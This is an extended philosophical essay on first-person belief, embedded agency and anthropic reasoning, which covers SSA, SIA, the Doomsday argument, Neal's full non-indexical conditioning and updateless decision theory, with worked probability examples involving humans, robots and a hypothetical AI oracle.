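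Cappelen and Dever would say that Betty can't perform the action "Al rolls up in a ball". In earlier work, Ninan objected that there is also an action of simply rolling up, which both of them can perform. Stephan Torre raised another problem with an example in which Anais has a magical power to make François duck but doesn't know about it. She can therefore perform the action "François ducks", and she has the same reasons to do so as François, but she still runs for help. It seems that she would also have to believe that she could make him duck.

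Cappelen and Dever reply that people sometimes do things they don't believe they can do. An exhausted runner may be sure she can't finish a race but still keep running and finish it. François could similarly duck without believing he can. He and Anais would then have all the same beliefs, including first-person ones, and still act differently. Cappelen and Dever suggest that habit could explain the difference, since François is used to ducking and Anais is not used to working magic.

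The dispute is over whether two rational people who act differently must differ in what they believe or want. Defenders of first-person belief assume that they must, while Cappelen and Dever let abilities and habits explain part of the difference. José Luis Bermúdez uses a stronger premise, that an explanation of an action is incomplete if anyone could have all the beliefs and desires it mentions and still not act. This premise is too strong, because thirst and a belief that there is water in the glass can explain why Alex picks it up, even though she would not have done so if someone had tied her to her chair.

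The weaker premise is plausible for people, but there is no obvious reason it should hold for every possible agent. But abilities don't explain why Perry's behavior changed in the supermarket, because he could have reached into his cart on any lap. Cappelen and Dever could reply that he came to believe that John Perry was the shopper with the torn sack. That explains the change only if the beliefs he holds under the name "John Perry" guide his own actions. The amnesiac Rudolf Lingens lacks this connection, because he reads his name in a biography without knowing that it is his.

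In *The Myth of the Essential Indexical*, Millikan (1990) describes names that guide a person's actions. She calls them active self-names, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency*. An active self-name is a mental name for a person whom one knows how to move directly. One may say it aloud as "I", but it isn't an indexical, because its reference doesn't depend on the context. A defender of first-person belief could reply that anything with this role is a first-person representation. The two sides then seem to disagree more about what to call the representation than about what goes on in the agent.

 

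Sceptics may find it harder to do without "now" than without "I". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Morgan (2019), who rejects Bermúdez's case for "I" but thinks that a parallel one for "now" succeeds. An active self-name can guide the same body for a lifetime, but a non-indexical mental name could not plausibly replace "now". The professor's belief about noon should get him out of his chair at noon and at no other time, so something in him has to change as time passes.

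### From a thermostat to a person

To act, an agent might need to represent itself, to locate itself, or only to have the right connection between its calculations and its outputs.

A thermostat needs only a connection to the room it regulates. It turns on the heating when its sensor reads below a set temperature, and it has no model of the house. The reading is about a particular room only because the sensor is there. If somebody moves the thermostat to another house, it will regulate that one with no internal changes.

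A chess program's model contains only the game. When it plays White, the program has to predict its own later moves, which it can do by assuming that White always picks its best move. It also needs information about which colour to choose moves for, which could be described as a belief that it is playing White. But the program can use the same calculation to play both sides or to analyse a game between two other players.

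Cappelen and Dever describe an imaginary robot, Robbie, and argue that it acts without any first-person belief. Robbie has a map centred on the centre of the Earth, on which it appears as one object among others, labelled R. To put a book on a table, Robbie's program finds the book nearest to R, closes the distance between them, and moves the book.

Suppose a technician swaps the labels in the programs of two such robots, R1 and R2. Each would plan its route from the other's position and might walk into a wall, even though its map would show every object in the right place. The label therefore functions partly like a belief such as "I am R1", and it can be wrong in a similar way. But Robbie can use the label without considering whether it is right.

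AIXI, an idealised agent devised by Marcus Hutter, stands outside the world it models. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only through the controller and observes it only through the screen. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and favours short programs. We can write the value of an action as:

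V(action) = sum over programs that fit the past of 2^(−length) × future reward

Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. The future reward is what AIXI would get by following the best plan for responding to later observations. Every program takes AIXI's actions as inputs, so AIXI doesn't have to work out which part of the world will carry out its choice. None of these programs can contain an exact copy of AIXI, because they are all computable and AIXI is not.

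AIXI's hypotheses can nevertheless include a location. If its observations come from a camera somewhere on a planet, a program that predicts them by simulating the planet must also specify where the camera is. Two programs could simulate the same planet with the camera in different places. These programs would resemble two centred worlds, and AIXI's formula would give each a weight. AIXI can therefore be uncertain about the location of its camera without representing itself.

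A program with access to its own source code is almost the reverse case. Suppose the depot program, A, has a model of the world that runs A once for each depot and adds up the results. If A returns "ship", the model returns 10,000 − 4,000 = 6,000, and if A returns "hold", the model returns 0. A can compute this from its own code and the model's. It has to represent itself, because the model refers to A, but it doesn't have to represent which depot it is in.

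Access to one's own code can also cause trouble. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, a program can take $5 or $10, and it searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. It takes $5 if it proves that doing so brings more, and otherwise takes $10. Let P be the statement "if the program takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets nothing".

If the program found a proof of P, it would take $5. The first half of P would then be true, and the second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement is true when its condition is false. So if there is a proof of P, P is true, and the program can prove this implication. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove P itself. Given enough time, it finds the proof and takes $5. A belief about its location would not help, because the problem comes from how it reasons about its own choice.

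People often act with little self-representation. Cappelen and Dever point out that nobody needs a plan to twitch a finger, and that a baseball player can run to the right spot for a catch without any beliefs about the geometry. But people can also learn something about themselves without realizing it is about them, such as from a mirror or a trail of sugar they have spilled. They then need some way to connect what they have learned to their own hands, which a first-person belief, or an active self-name, can provide.

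### Finding oneself and knowing where one is

Demski and Garrabrant call an agent embedded if it is part of the world it models. They note that such an agent's action is just another fact about its environment, rather than a separate input. To predict the consequences of an action, the agent has to know which events in its model depend on its choice. If the depot program's model marked only the southern copy as depending on its answer, the program would expect to lose $4,000 by shipping. It would hold, and the firm would miss a gain of $6,000.

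Designers can sometimes specify in advance where an agent's copies are. A commenter on *Publication of “Anthropic Decision Theory”*, which announced Armstrong's paper, says we can then describe the situation as a game for one player who can't tell some positions apart. If we don't know where the copies are, the agent must first find them in the world, a separate problem that the commenter calls "Cartesian uncertainty".

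The agent needs to find the things that would change if its answer changed. If it looks for exact copies of its code, it will miss the same program written in another programming language. If it looks for matching behaviour, it may include things that don't depend on its answer. For example, a recording that always plays "ship" matches the depot program when the program answers "ship", but the recording would still play "ship" if the program answered "hold".

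Finding the agent's instances is self-recognition, which differs from self-location. Lewis compares factual knowledge to a map that lacks a dot marking the map's own location. A successful search adds a mark for every instance of the agent, and every instance ends up with the same marked map. The belief "I am here" would single out one instance, which matching code and behaviour can't do if the instances have the same code and input.

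Even if there is only one mark, the agent needs a further step to conclude "I am here". Lingens might read that exactly one person in the world is looking at a certain page, and that this person is on the sixth floor at Stanford. To conclude that he is on the sixth floor, he must also believe that he himself is looking at that page. Milano calls this the pathfinder mode of reasoning, in which one works out one's own location from facts about the world. The oracle can skip this step because it evaluates what would happen if all its instances gave the same answer.

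The oracle's search therefore involves self-representation, but not self-awareness in the demanding sense of recognising the instances as itself. Perry similarly saw the man in the mirror without realising who it was. Another computer could find the same instances by running the same search with the same description of the oracle's program, but only the oracle's calculation determines what those instances answer.

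This connection can fail if engineers update the oracle's program but not its stored description of the program. The oracle would then search for instances of the old version, and might choose an answer that is excellent for them but poor for itself.

Some philosophers would still find a first-person element in the oracle's last step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the view that practical reasoning is always about what one will do oneself, and so must end in an intention such as "I will duck". But it also mentions the alternative that the intention's content is just "to duck", with no subject. If that is possible, the oracle could intend to answer B without thinking about who will answer.

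## What an observer reference class is for, and who belongs to it

Dai's oracle never works out what fraction of observers share its evidence. Someone who uses SSA has to, and the reference class is the population in which she takes the fraction:

P(evidence if a theory is true) = class members with that evidence / all class members

She makes both counts in the world the theory describes, then combines the resulting fraction with the theory's prior probability in the usual way. The size of the class is the denominator, so changing the class can change what she concludes from the same evidence.

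Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the machine creates one person. If it lands tails, the machine creates one person and three chimpanzees. In either case, six technicians watch from outside. You know all this, and you know that you are the person the machine created.

| Reference class | Your share after heads | Your share after tails | Credence in heads |
|---|---|---|---|
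| The person | 1/1 | 1/1 | 1/2 |
| The person and any chimpanzees | 1/1 | 1/4 | 4/5 |
| The person, any chimpanzees and the technicians | 1/7 | 1/10 | 10/17, about 0.59 |

Your evidence is the same in every row. If the three chimpanzees also existed after heads, including them would make your share of the class 1/4 after either result and leave your credence at 1/2, so they matter only because their number depends on the coin. Under SIA, all three classes give 1/2, because multiplying each world's probability by the number of class members in it cancels the denominator of your share.

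### The Doomsday argument

The most notorious use of this denominator is the Doomsday argument, which the philosopher John Leslie developed and credited to the physicist Brandon Carter. The statistician Radford Neal works through it with figures in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). You are roughly the 60 billionth human to be born. Suppose humanity will either die out after 100 billion births or colonise the galaxy and reach 100 trillion, and that ordinary evidence about risks such as asteroids and wars makes the two outcomes equally likely.

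If your reference class is all humans, the probability of having your birth rank is 1 in 100 billion if humanity dies out early and 1 in 100 trillion if it doesn't. Your rank is therefore a thousand times more probable if humanity dies out early, so your credence in colonisation should fall from 1/2 to about 0.001.

Neal considers this absurd, mainly because the answer depends on the class. If the class includes other great apes that are clever enough, then research into whether apes can learn language affects our prospects of colonising the galaxy. If it excludes people with computers implanted in their brains, and only such people would colonise the galaxy, the argument may no longer count against colonisation. He also imagines archaeologists discovering that another 100 billion people once lived in China. This would raise the early-extinction total to 200 billion and double the odds of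 colonisation, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500.

A defender could accept the Chinese example, since a higher birth rank is new evidence. The ape and implant examples are harder to accept because their predictions depend on a decision about whom to count.

### Bostrom's observer-moments

Bostrom wants a rule that supports ordinary science without forcing anyone to accept the Doomsday argument. The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), as first stated, covers uncertainty about who one is but not about what time it is. In *Observation Selection Theory*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, he therefore replaces observers with observer-moments, which are brief segments of an observer's life.

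Bostrom's example is Mr Amnesiac, the only observer who ever exists. He spends two hours in one room and then an hour in another, and he can't remember how long he has been anywhere. There is nobody else he might be, but two thirds of his observer-moments are in the first room, so his credence that he is there should be 2/3. Bostrom suggests measuring the moments in subjective time, so a mind running on a faster computer would have more of them per second.

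Observer-moments also allow a person's reference class to change. In one version of the incubator, the machine creates two men after heads, one with a black beard and one with a white beard, but only the black-bearded man after tails. They spend an hour in the dark and then an hour with the lights on, and each man's hour counts as one observer-moment. If all of these moments belong to the class, the moment in which a man knows he has a black beard is one of four after heads and one of two after tails. When he sees his beard, his credence in heads should therefore be 1/3. This is a small-scale Doomsday argument, since his evidence counts against the outcome with the extra person.

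If his class contains only moments when someone knows his own beard is black, the fraction is 1 whichever way the coin landed, and his credence in heads stays at 1/2.

But it seems that his credence in heads should fall to 1/3 anyway. In the dark, he thought he was certain to have a black beard if the coin landed tails and had an even chance of one if it landed heads. Conditionalizing on having a black beard then gives heads a credence of 1/3. Bostrom answers that the man loses information as well as gaining it when the lights come on. He no longer knows that this is a moment of ignorance about his beard, and "this moment" now refers to a different moment. He therefore doesn't have to update his earlier credences in the ordinary way. Bostrom concludes that the man may use a new reference class, but not that he must.

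The simplest rule would include only moments that you can't tell apart from your own. Bostrom rejects this rule because every member of such a class has the same evidence, so the fraction of members with that evidence is 1 on any theory where somebody has it. Suppose two equally likely theories each put three men in three rooms. On the first theory, two have black beards and one has a white beard. On the second, one has a black beard and two have white beards. You are one of the men, and your beard is black. The narrowest class leaves the probability of the first theory at 1/2, while a class of all three men raises it to 2/3, which Bostrom takes to be right. The narrowest class would also prevent a measurement of the cosmic background radiation from counting against a theory on which only a few deluded observers get our reading.

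The incubator and the three rooms are hard to reconcile. Bostrom avoids the shift to 1/3 in the incubator with a class of people who know they have black beards, but the same class gives the answer he rejects in the three rooms. He needs a reason to draw the class differently besides getting better-looking answers. He suggests looking for a rule under which the largest expected fraction of the observer-moments that apply it would be right, but he admits that it is hard to say when two observer-moments are applying the same rule.

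He suspects that some freedom in choosing a class will remain, just as reasonable people can start with different prior probabilities. Neal objects that a prior expresses a belief about the world, whereas a choice of class expresses at most an ethical judgement. Armstrong compares the class with the population one cares about. Neal's view seems better to me, because two people could agree about everything in the coin example and still pick different rows of the table.

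In the next chapter, *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, Bostrom uses the freedom to choose a reference class to sort good anthropic arguments from bad ones. An argument is more rigorous if it works for every class a reasonable person might choose. To trust our measurement of the background radiation, we only need to include moments slightly different from our own, since most readings cluster around the true value. The Doomsday argument requires us to include people in the distant future, who may have quite different concerns and minds that run on different hardware. This test is a sensible guide to which conclusions to trust, but it doesn't help someone who needs a credence when reasonable classes lead to different answers.

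Sleeping Beauty is in that position. Suppose her class contains her wakings and also n observer-moments from outside the experiment, which exist whichever way the coin lands. Bostrom's method then gives:

credence in heads = (n + 2) / (3n + 4)

Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 with no outsiders, 3/7 with one, and about 0.35 with ten, and it approaches 1/3 as the number of outsiders grows. Bostrom presents this as a synthesis of the halfer and thirder positions. It also means Beauty can't settle on a credence until she decides whether to count people who have nothing to do with the coin.

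### Animals, machines and people who never ask

*How to Select Observers* (2020) defines an observer as a self-aware entity that can process external information. Dai's oracle would count as an observer if searching for its own program is enough for self-awareness, but not if self-awareness requires experience. Tomasik doubts that there is a sharp boundary between observers and other things. He asks whether observers include a short computer program that prints one of its own variables, an arrow pointing at itself, or a particle detector.

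If the reference class includes all conscious animals, it is surprising that we are human. *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (2017) points out that humans are a tiny minority even among mammals. It keeps all conscious observers in the class but gives more weight to those with more conscious experience, which makes a random sample of consciousness much more likely to come from a human mind.

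Standish (2008), in *Ants are not Conscious*, uses the fact that we are human to infer who belongs to the reference class. Suppose there are a million ants for every person, and you start with a credence of 1/2 that ants are conscious. The probability that a random conscious being is a person rather than an ant is about one in a million if ants are conscious, and 1 if they aren't. Finding that you are a person would therefore make you almost certain that ants aren't conscious. But this only works if consciousness is the condition for membership. Standish also mentions the view that the class should contain only those who can understand anthropic arguments. On that view, ants are outside the class whether or not they are conscious, so you can't infer anything about their consciousness from being human.

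A class of people who think about the question would be narrower still. The Doomsday argument would then be about how many people will ever consider it, and that total might be small because humanity dies out or because people lose interest.

For machines, a test from Neal is more helpful than a definition. He argues that two reasoners with the same information should agree, and imagines observers who each have a partner of another type. We can make the partners computers. On theory A, there are ten people and ten computers, and on theory B, there are ten people and a hundred computers. Each person is paired with one computer, so on theory B ninety computers have no partner. The theories start out equally likely, and you find that you have a partner.

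- If you count only people, you were certain to have a partner on either theory, so your credence in A stays at 1/2.
- If your partner counts only computers, it had a 1/10 chance of a partner on theory B, so its credence in A rises to 10/11.
- If you both count people and computers together, your evidence has a probability of 10/20 on theory A and 10/110 on theory B, and you both reach 11/13, or about 0.85.

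Under SSA, you can agree with the computer in this case only if you include it in your reference class, and the calculation doesn't depend on whether the computer has experiences. An SSA defender could reply that you and the computer have slightly different information, since only you can truthfully say "I am a person". The defender would then have to explain why that difference should affect your views about how many computers exist. Under SIA, you both keep a credence of 1/2 even if each of you includes only your own kind in the reference class.

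### Sampling without observers

Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that anthropic reasoning is not specifically about observers. In one of Leslie's puzzles, an experimenter gives emeralds to three people in one century and to five thousand in a later one. If you have an emerald but don't know which century it is, SSA gives a probability of 5000/5003 that you are in the later group. Burock replaces the people with green balls, three in one group and five thousand in another. If you have one of the balls but don't know which group it came from, the probability that it came from the larger group is again 5000/5003.

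The probability that a marble came from a particular box depends on how it was selected. Burock describes two boxes, one with a single marble and the other with a hundred. If someone picks a box at random and shows you a marble from it, the marble is equally likely to have come from either box. If they instead draw at random from all 101 marbles, the probability that it came from the fuller box is 100/101.

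Burock thinks choosing between two theories of the universe is like the first procedure. On this view, only one universe exists and you were going to observe yourself in whichever one it was, so SIA is wrong to favour the theory with more observers. Defenders of SIA would deny that your existence was guaranteed. The marble example can't settle that disagreement, but it does show that the arithmetic works equally well for things that aren't observers.

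Burock reports that Bostrom replied that drawing a ball from an urn is a physical process of selection, while nothing physically selects which observer you are. Burock answers that you might wake up with a ball beside you and have no idea how it got there. This weakens the contrast but doesn't quite remove it, because somebody could in principle find out how the ball got there, while it isn't clear what anyone could discover about how you came to be one observer rather than another.

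Choosing a reference class is an old problem in probability generally. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who observed in 1949 that one event can belong to many classes, each of which gives it a different probability. The paper doesn't regard this as a real difficulty, because one can choose a prediction method designed to give accurate frequencies on the sets one cares about. An insurer can check the method's accuracy against past claims, but someone comparing theories of the whole universe has no similar record.

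Tomasik draws a different lesson from everyday forecasting. To predict how long your marriage will last, you might look at marriages in general because you have too little data about people like you. With more data, you would narrow the class to people of your age, country and education. The broad class only makes up for missing data, and in principle you should use everything you know.

### Conditioning on everything one remembers

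Neal's own proposal, full non-indexical conditioning, follows this advice. You condition on the fact that somebody exists with exactly your memories, including irrelevant ones such as the name of your kindergarten teacher, but not on the fact that this person is you. The method needs only a probability that someone with those memories would exist if a given theory were true, and no reference class.

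Neal illustrates why the irrelevant memories matter. You take part in an experiment with between one and twenty subjects, with each number equally likely. Every subject tosses a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on somebody having got this sequence, the probability is 1/8 with one subject and about 0.93 with twenty, so the evidence favours twenty over one by about 7 to 1. But you also know that somebody with this sequence has your hair colour, your schooling and your taste in food. If each subject has a tiny probability ε of matching you in every respect, including the tosses, the probability that one of n subjects does is almost exactly nε, so the evidence now favours twenty subjects over one by 20 to 1.

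Neal gets the same ratio by reasoning that "I" was twenty times as likely to be recruited if there were twenty places. A detailed enough description can therefore replace the indexical.

The method also blocks the Doomsday argument. Your memories include your approximate birth rank, and the probability that the 60 billionth human has all your other memories is the same however many humans come later. Your credence in colonisation therefore stays at 1/2. You can still trust your instruments, because someone with all your memories is much more likely to remember a reading of 2.7 kelvin if that is the true value.

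This last result holds only if the universe is too small to contain duplicates of you. Neal estimates that there are about 10 to the power of 30 billion possible sets of human memories, and that the observable universe has room for perhaps 10⁴² observers, so duplicates are unlikely unless the whole universe is vastly larger than the part we can see. But many cosmologists think it may be infinite. Tomasik points out that in a large enough universe, somebody has your memories whichever theory is true, so conditioning on that fact doesn't help you decide between the theories.

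In smaller universes, Neal's rule favours theories on which there are more observers. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, illustrate this with a reasoner called Alice, who wants to know how often life arises on suitable planets and starts with a prior spread evenly over orders of magnitude. Her existence alone makes her 99.9% certain that the frequency is above one in a thousand, even if she has never looked at the sky.

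Neal accepts some results of this kind. If two theories agree about the size of the universe and differ only in how densely observers fill it, he thinks it is correct to favour the denser one, partly because companions would otherwise disagree. I find it hard to believe that someone in a prison cell should be 99.9% confident, but Neal at least gives a reason for his rule that doesn't depend on who counts as an observer.

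### Adding a selection term

Brewer and colleagues keep Neal's condition and add another, that Alice is the one selected from a population. They call the result full indexical conditioning:

P(Alice exists and is selected) = P(Alice exists) × P(Alice is selected if she exists)

In the main example, Alice was born in Wales and has spent her life in a cell. She has read about Wales and the United States but doesn't know their populations. Each Welsh person has a tiny probability ε of being exactly like Alice, so the probability that she exists is about ε times the population of Wales. If the reference class is everyone in the two countries, the probability of selecting her from it is 1 divided by their combined population. The product of these two probabilities is proportional to Wales's share of the combined population.

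Suppose Alice starts by treating every possible share as equally likely, so her credence that Wales has more people than the United States is 1/2. Multiplying by the share makes larger shares more probable and raises her credence to 3/4. This is badly wrong, but Brewer and colleagues answer that any statistical method can mislead someone with unusual data. Someone from Monaco who knew as little as Alice would make a similar mistake about Monaco, but most people live in larger countries and would be less badly misled.

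For the Doomsday argument, Alice's exact description includes her birth rank. If the total number of humans, N, is at least as large as her rank, the probability that she exists is ε regardless of N, and the probability of selecting her is 1/N. The product is proportional to 1/N, which is the factor in the original argument. Brewer and colleagues accept this and describe it as a mild penalty on very large totals. With Neal's figures, the penalty is a factor of a thousand.

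The selection term removes Alice's confidence that life is common. A universe with more observers is more likely to contain her, but she is a smaller fraction of its observers, and the two effects cancel. Her existence is evidence only against theories on which there would probably be no observers.

This makes a reference class necessary again. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of class doesn't affect substantive conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question. If they widen Alice's class to the United Kingdom and North America, her evidence bears on Wales's share of the new total. That share is the United Kingdom's share of the total multiplied by Wales's share of the United Kingdom, so she learns a little about both. But to learn about Wales's share of the United Kingdom, she must use a class at least as large as the United Kingdom. If she includes only herself,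 the selection term disappears and she is using Neal's rule again.

The argument works when the shares are independent in Alice's prior. It fails for the coin and the chimpanzees because a single toss fixes all the shares. The person the machine creates is equally likely to be Alice after heads and after tails, so only the selection term matters, and it reproduces the table. A class containing the person and any chimpanzees gives heads a probability of 4/5, and adding the technicians gives 10/17. Both classes include everyone whose existence depends on the coin, so it is hard to see why either would be too small. Brewer and colleagues say that dependent priors are normal in applications of their method, so the failure matters beyond this example.

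They are more convincing about consciousness. They say a reference class is any population that a thing can represent, so one can use a particular rock to learn about rocks in general without supposing that rocks are conscious. To explain selection, they imagine a professor writing a program that analyses its user's memories. The professor can't predict which of the universe's N observers will use the program. This explanation doesn't require a soul waiting to find out which body it will get.

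### A reasoner without experiences

None of these calculations requires consciousness. Burock describes a robot, lost in a library, that reads "You are here" on a map and stores that position as its own location. Burock also suggests that a language model with sensors could take the observer's place in any anthropic puzzle. However, the guidance such a machine would get depends on which proposal it follows.

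Dai's oracle has one instance in world 1 (weight 0.6) and three in world 2 (weight 0.4). If the reference class contains only conscious beings, an oracle without experiences isn't a member, so it can't use SSA to find its own share of the class. If the class contains only the oracle's instances, which all have the same evidence, SSA leaves the credence in world 2 at 0.4.

Under Neal's rule, the oracle asks whether something with exactly its records exists. If the instances are identical, such a thing exists in both worlds, and the credence is again 0.4. If each instance also stores its own long random number, irrelevant to the question, then a particular number is about three times as likely to turn up somewhere in world 2, and the credence rises to 2/3, as under SIA. This sensitivity to irrelevant details is easy to overlook in people, because their memories always differ slightly, but a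 program's designer could change the credence by adding or removing the random number with one line of code.

The random number does not affect the method of Brewer and colleagues, because in world 2 the extra chances of a match are spread over more instances. But the method does depend on which other machines the oracle includes in its reference class. If the class contains only the oracle's own instances, the credence in world 2 is 0.4. If it also contains six unrelated computers that exist in both worlds, the oracle's instances make up 1/7 of the class in world 1 and 3/9 in world 2, and the credence is about 0.61. The oracle's own procedure can leave out the six computers unless they change the effects of its answers.

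## Choosing a policy instead of estimating where one is

Dai generalized the oracle's procedure into updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the discussion site LessWrong.

### What would follow from an output

Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with source code S. The algorithm receives an input X, a bit string containing everything the AI remembers and perceives, and must work out which output string Y to return.

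The agent compares outputs by what would follow if S returned them on input X. If S returned Y, any program that runs S on X as one of its steps would receive Y. The choice of output would also indirectly affect any program that runs S′, which has different code but always gives the same output as S. Dai treats a physical world as a large program that runs S somewhere inside it, so the agent's choice of output affects how that program unfolds.

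The agent doesn't know which program its world corresponds to, so it has preferences about a whole list of candidates. A utility function U gives a value to each combination of histories, with one history for each candidate program. The agent then picks the Y that maximises:

sum over combinations of histories of P(histories if S returns Y on X) × U(histories)

The probabilities in this formula express uncertainty about mathematics, since someone with a program's complete code may still be unable to work out what it will do. Dai assumes that the agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that estimates them, but leaves open how it would work. Another open problem is how to translate people's preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. If the agent's preferences about each candidate world don't depend on what happens in the others, U becomes a weighted sum over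 worlds, as in the oracle's formula.

Like the oracle's formula, this one has no term for the probability that the current run of S is any particular run. If the message in the depot example named the depot, the two inputs would differ, and S could return "ship" in the north and "hold" in the south, for a gain of $10,000 instead of $6,000. Information about location is therefore still valuable, but the agent receives it as part of the input and needs no credence about where it is.

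An agent that never updates can still learn, as Dai's example of an urn shows. The urn contains five red and five white balls, and before each draw the AI has to state a probability that the next ball is red. Its score is logarithmic, so it loses heavily if it is confident and wrong. Suppose the first ball is red. S's output on the input "red" affects the score only in the orderings that begin with a red ball, and in 4/9 of those the second ball is red too. The output with the best average score is therefore 4/9, the same probability the AI would get by updating in the usual way. The orderings that begin with white keep their weight, but they don't affect which output is best.

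The two methods give different answers when an output affects worlds that the input rules out. In Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging problem, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. Suppose the agent starts with $100 and the predictor is never wrong. An agent that pays ends up with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses has $100 either way. But an agent that has updated on heads sees only a choice between keeping $100 and losing it, so it refuses. By Dai's formula, paying is better as long as the predictor is right more than 50.5% of the time.

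In 2010, Dai corrected a flaw in the 2009 version. Suppose two copies receive the inputs "1" and "2", and they win $10 if one answers A and the other answers B. The best output for "1" depends on what S returns on "2", and vice versa, so nothing in the formula prevents both copies from answering A. The corrected version first chooses a complete policy, such as "A on 1 and B on 2", and then returns whatever that policy prescribes for the input received. Both copies do the same calculation, so they pick the same policy if they break ties in the same way.

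Benja Fallenstein defined a simpler version in *SUDT* (2014), whose title stands for "Simple Updateless Decision Theory". A problem in SUDT consists of:

- a set of possible worlds, each with a prior probability;
- a set of situations in which the agent might have to choose, each defined by the information available there;
- the actions open to the agent in each situation;
- the outcome of each policy in each world, and the utility of each outcome.

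The agent chooses the policy that maximises:

V(policy) = sum over worlds of P(world) × utility(outcome of the policy in that world)

SUDT takes the outcomes as given, so it avoids the problem of mathematical intuition. It also assumes that the agent's choices don't affect the probabilities of the worlds. A commenter raised the case where somebody looks at what the agent did before deciding whether to toss a coin. One solution is to include in each world how the coin would land if tossed.

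### Psy-Kosh's problem

A LessWrong user called Psy-Kosh came up with a problem in which the best policy conflicts with an ordinary update. Ten people want a charity to receive as much money as possible. They go into separate rooms, and an organiser tosses a fair coin. After heads, the organiser picks one of them at random to be a decider. After tails, the organiser picks nine. Each person learns whether they are a decider, but not how many others there are. The deciders then say yes or no, and the organiser donates as follows:

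| | Heads, one decider | Tails, nine deciders |
|---|---|---|
| All deciders say yes | $100 | $1,000 |
| All deciders say no | $700 | $700 |
| The deciders disagree | Cannot happen | Nothing |

If the ten discuss this beforehand, they should agree to say no. A unanimous yes is worth 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $550, and a unanimous no is worth $700. SUDT gives the same result if people can have different instructions. If just one of the ten would say yes, the average donation is $355, and all other splits are worth less.

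Now suppose the organiser tells you that you are a decider. This had a probability of 9/10 after tails and 1/10 after heads, so your credence in tails should rise from 1/2 to 9/10. A unanimous yes now seems to be worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, which is more than $700. Every decider can reason this way, and if they all do, they all say yes and the charity gets $150 less on average than under the original plan.

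Psy-Kosh adapted this problem from a puzzle of Yudkowsky's, in which a coin determines whether 18 copies of you wake in green rooms and 2 in red rooms, or the reverse. If all the copies in green rooms agree to a bet, each of them gains $1 and each copy in a red room loses $3. Beforehand, the bet has an expected value of −$20 for the whole group. But a copy that wakes in a green room and updates to 90% confidence that 18 of the rooms are green values it at +$5.60. Yudkowsky thought this counted against updating on anthropic evidence. But Psy-Kosh's ten people exist whichever way the coin lands, remember everything and know who they are, so the conflict doesn't depend on self-locating belief.

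Neither $550 nor $910 is a miscalculation. Imagine 1,000 rounds with the usual frequencies:

| Your position | Rounds | Donation if all say yes | Donation if all say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider, tails | 450 | $1,000 | $700 |
| Decider, heads | 50 | $100 | $700 |
| Not a decider, tails | 50 | $1,000 | $700 |
| Not a decider, heads | 450 | $100 | $700 |

A policy of saying yes brings in an average of $910 per round in the 500 rounds where you are a decider and $190 in the other 500. Compared with saying no, it gains $210 per round in the first group and loses $510 per round in the second. When you update on being a decider, you leave out the second group. That would be right if your reasoning made no difference there, but the $910 figure assumes that the other deciders reason as you do, and they still do when you aren't a decider.

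In the discussion below *SUDT*, Fallenstein points out that changing an agent's values can often have the same effect as updating. If you assign the same value to every round in which you aren't a decider, whatever the charity receives, you will prefer "yes" without updating. But you would then care about the charity's income only when you are a decider, and nobody in Psy-Kosh's problem has that goal.

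Fallenstein also doubts that updating is a disguised statement about values, because the fixed value placed on never existing sometimes affects the decision. Suppose a predictor creates you only if it predicts that you will press a painful button. To decide whether to press it, you would have to compare a life that includes the pain with the value you put on never existing, which someone who updates on their own existence doesn't need to consider.

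### Remedies for the conflict

One proposal is to keep the 90% but divide the credit. A commenter on *SUDT* suggests that you should take into account that you are only partly responsible for a joint decision, and Bostrom had suggested the same to Yudkowsky for the puzzle with copies. In Psy-Kosh's problem, each decider is responsible for a ninth of the donation after tails and for all of it after heads:

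- Yes is worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110.
- No is worth 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140.

This gives the right answer, and both figures are a fifth of what they were before the coin toss, but it works only because dividing by nine exactly cancels the update. It is also hard to defend as an account of responsibility, since after tails any one of the nine could prevent the donation by disagreeing.

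Another approach is to hold the other people's answers fixed, as a causal decision theorist would. If you expect the others to say no, saying yes is worth only 0.1 × $100 = $10, because after tails it causes a disagreement. So the group's plan to say no is stable even for people who update. But if you expect the others to say yes, yes is worth $910 and no is worth $70, so a plan to say yes is also stable. This reasoning doesn't give a decider any reason to prefer the better plan.

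One might instead argue that you shouldn't update, because there was always going to be at least one decider, so the deciders as a group learn nothing from the announcement. Saying yes is then worth $550 again. But suppose each decider can also make a private bet that wins $1 if the coin landed tails and loses $2 if it landed heads. With a credence of 1/2, you would turn it down. Over the 1,000 rounds, you would be offered the bet 500 times, and always accepting it would win you $450 and lose you $100. The best policy is therefore to accept the private bet and say no to the organiser. You can't get both choices by multiplying the payoffs by a single credence in tails.

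It seems best to keep the 90% credence as an answer to how the coin landed, and to choose between yes and no by comparing policies. Fallenstein allows for this division, and suggests that updated probabilities may be good for satisfying one's curiosity about the world even where they give the wrong result in an expected utility calculation. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* supports part of this division by arguing that SIA, and SSA with a very broad reference class, are independently justified as rules for belief, so working badly with EDT doesn't show that they are mistaken.

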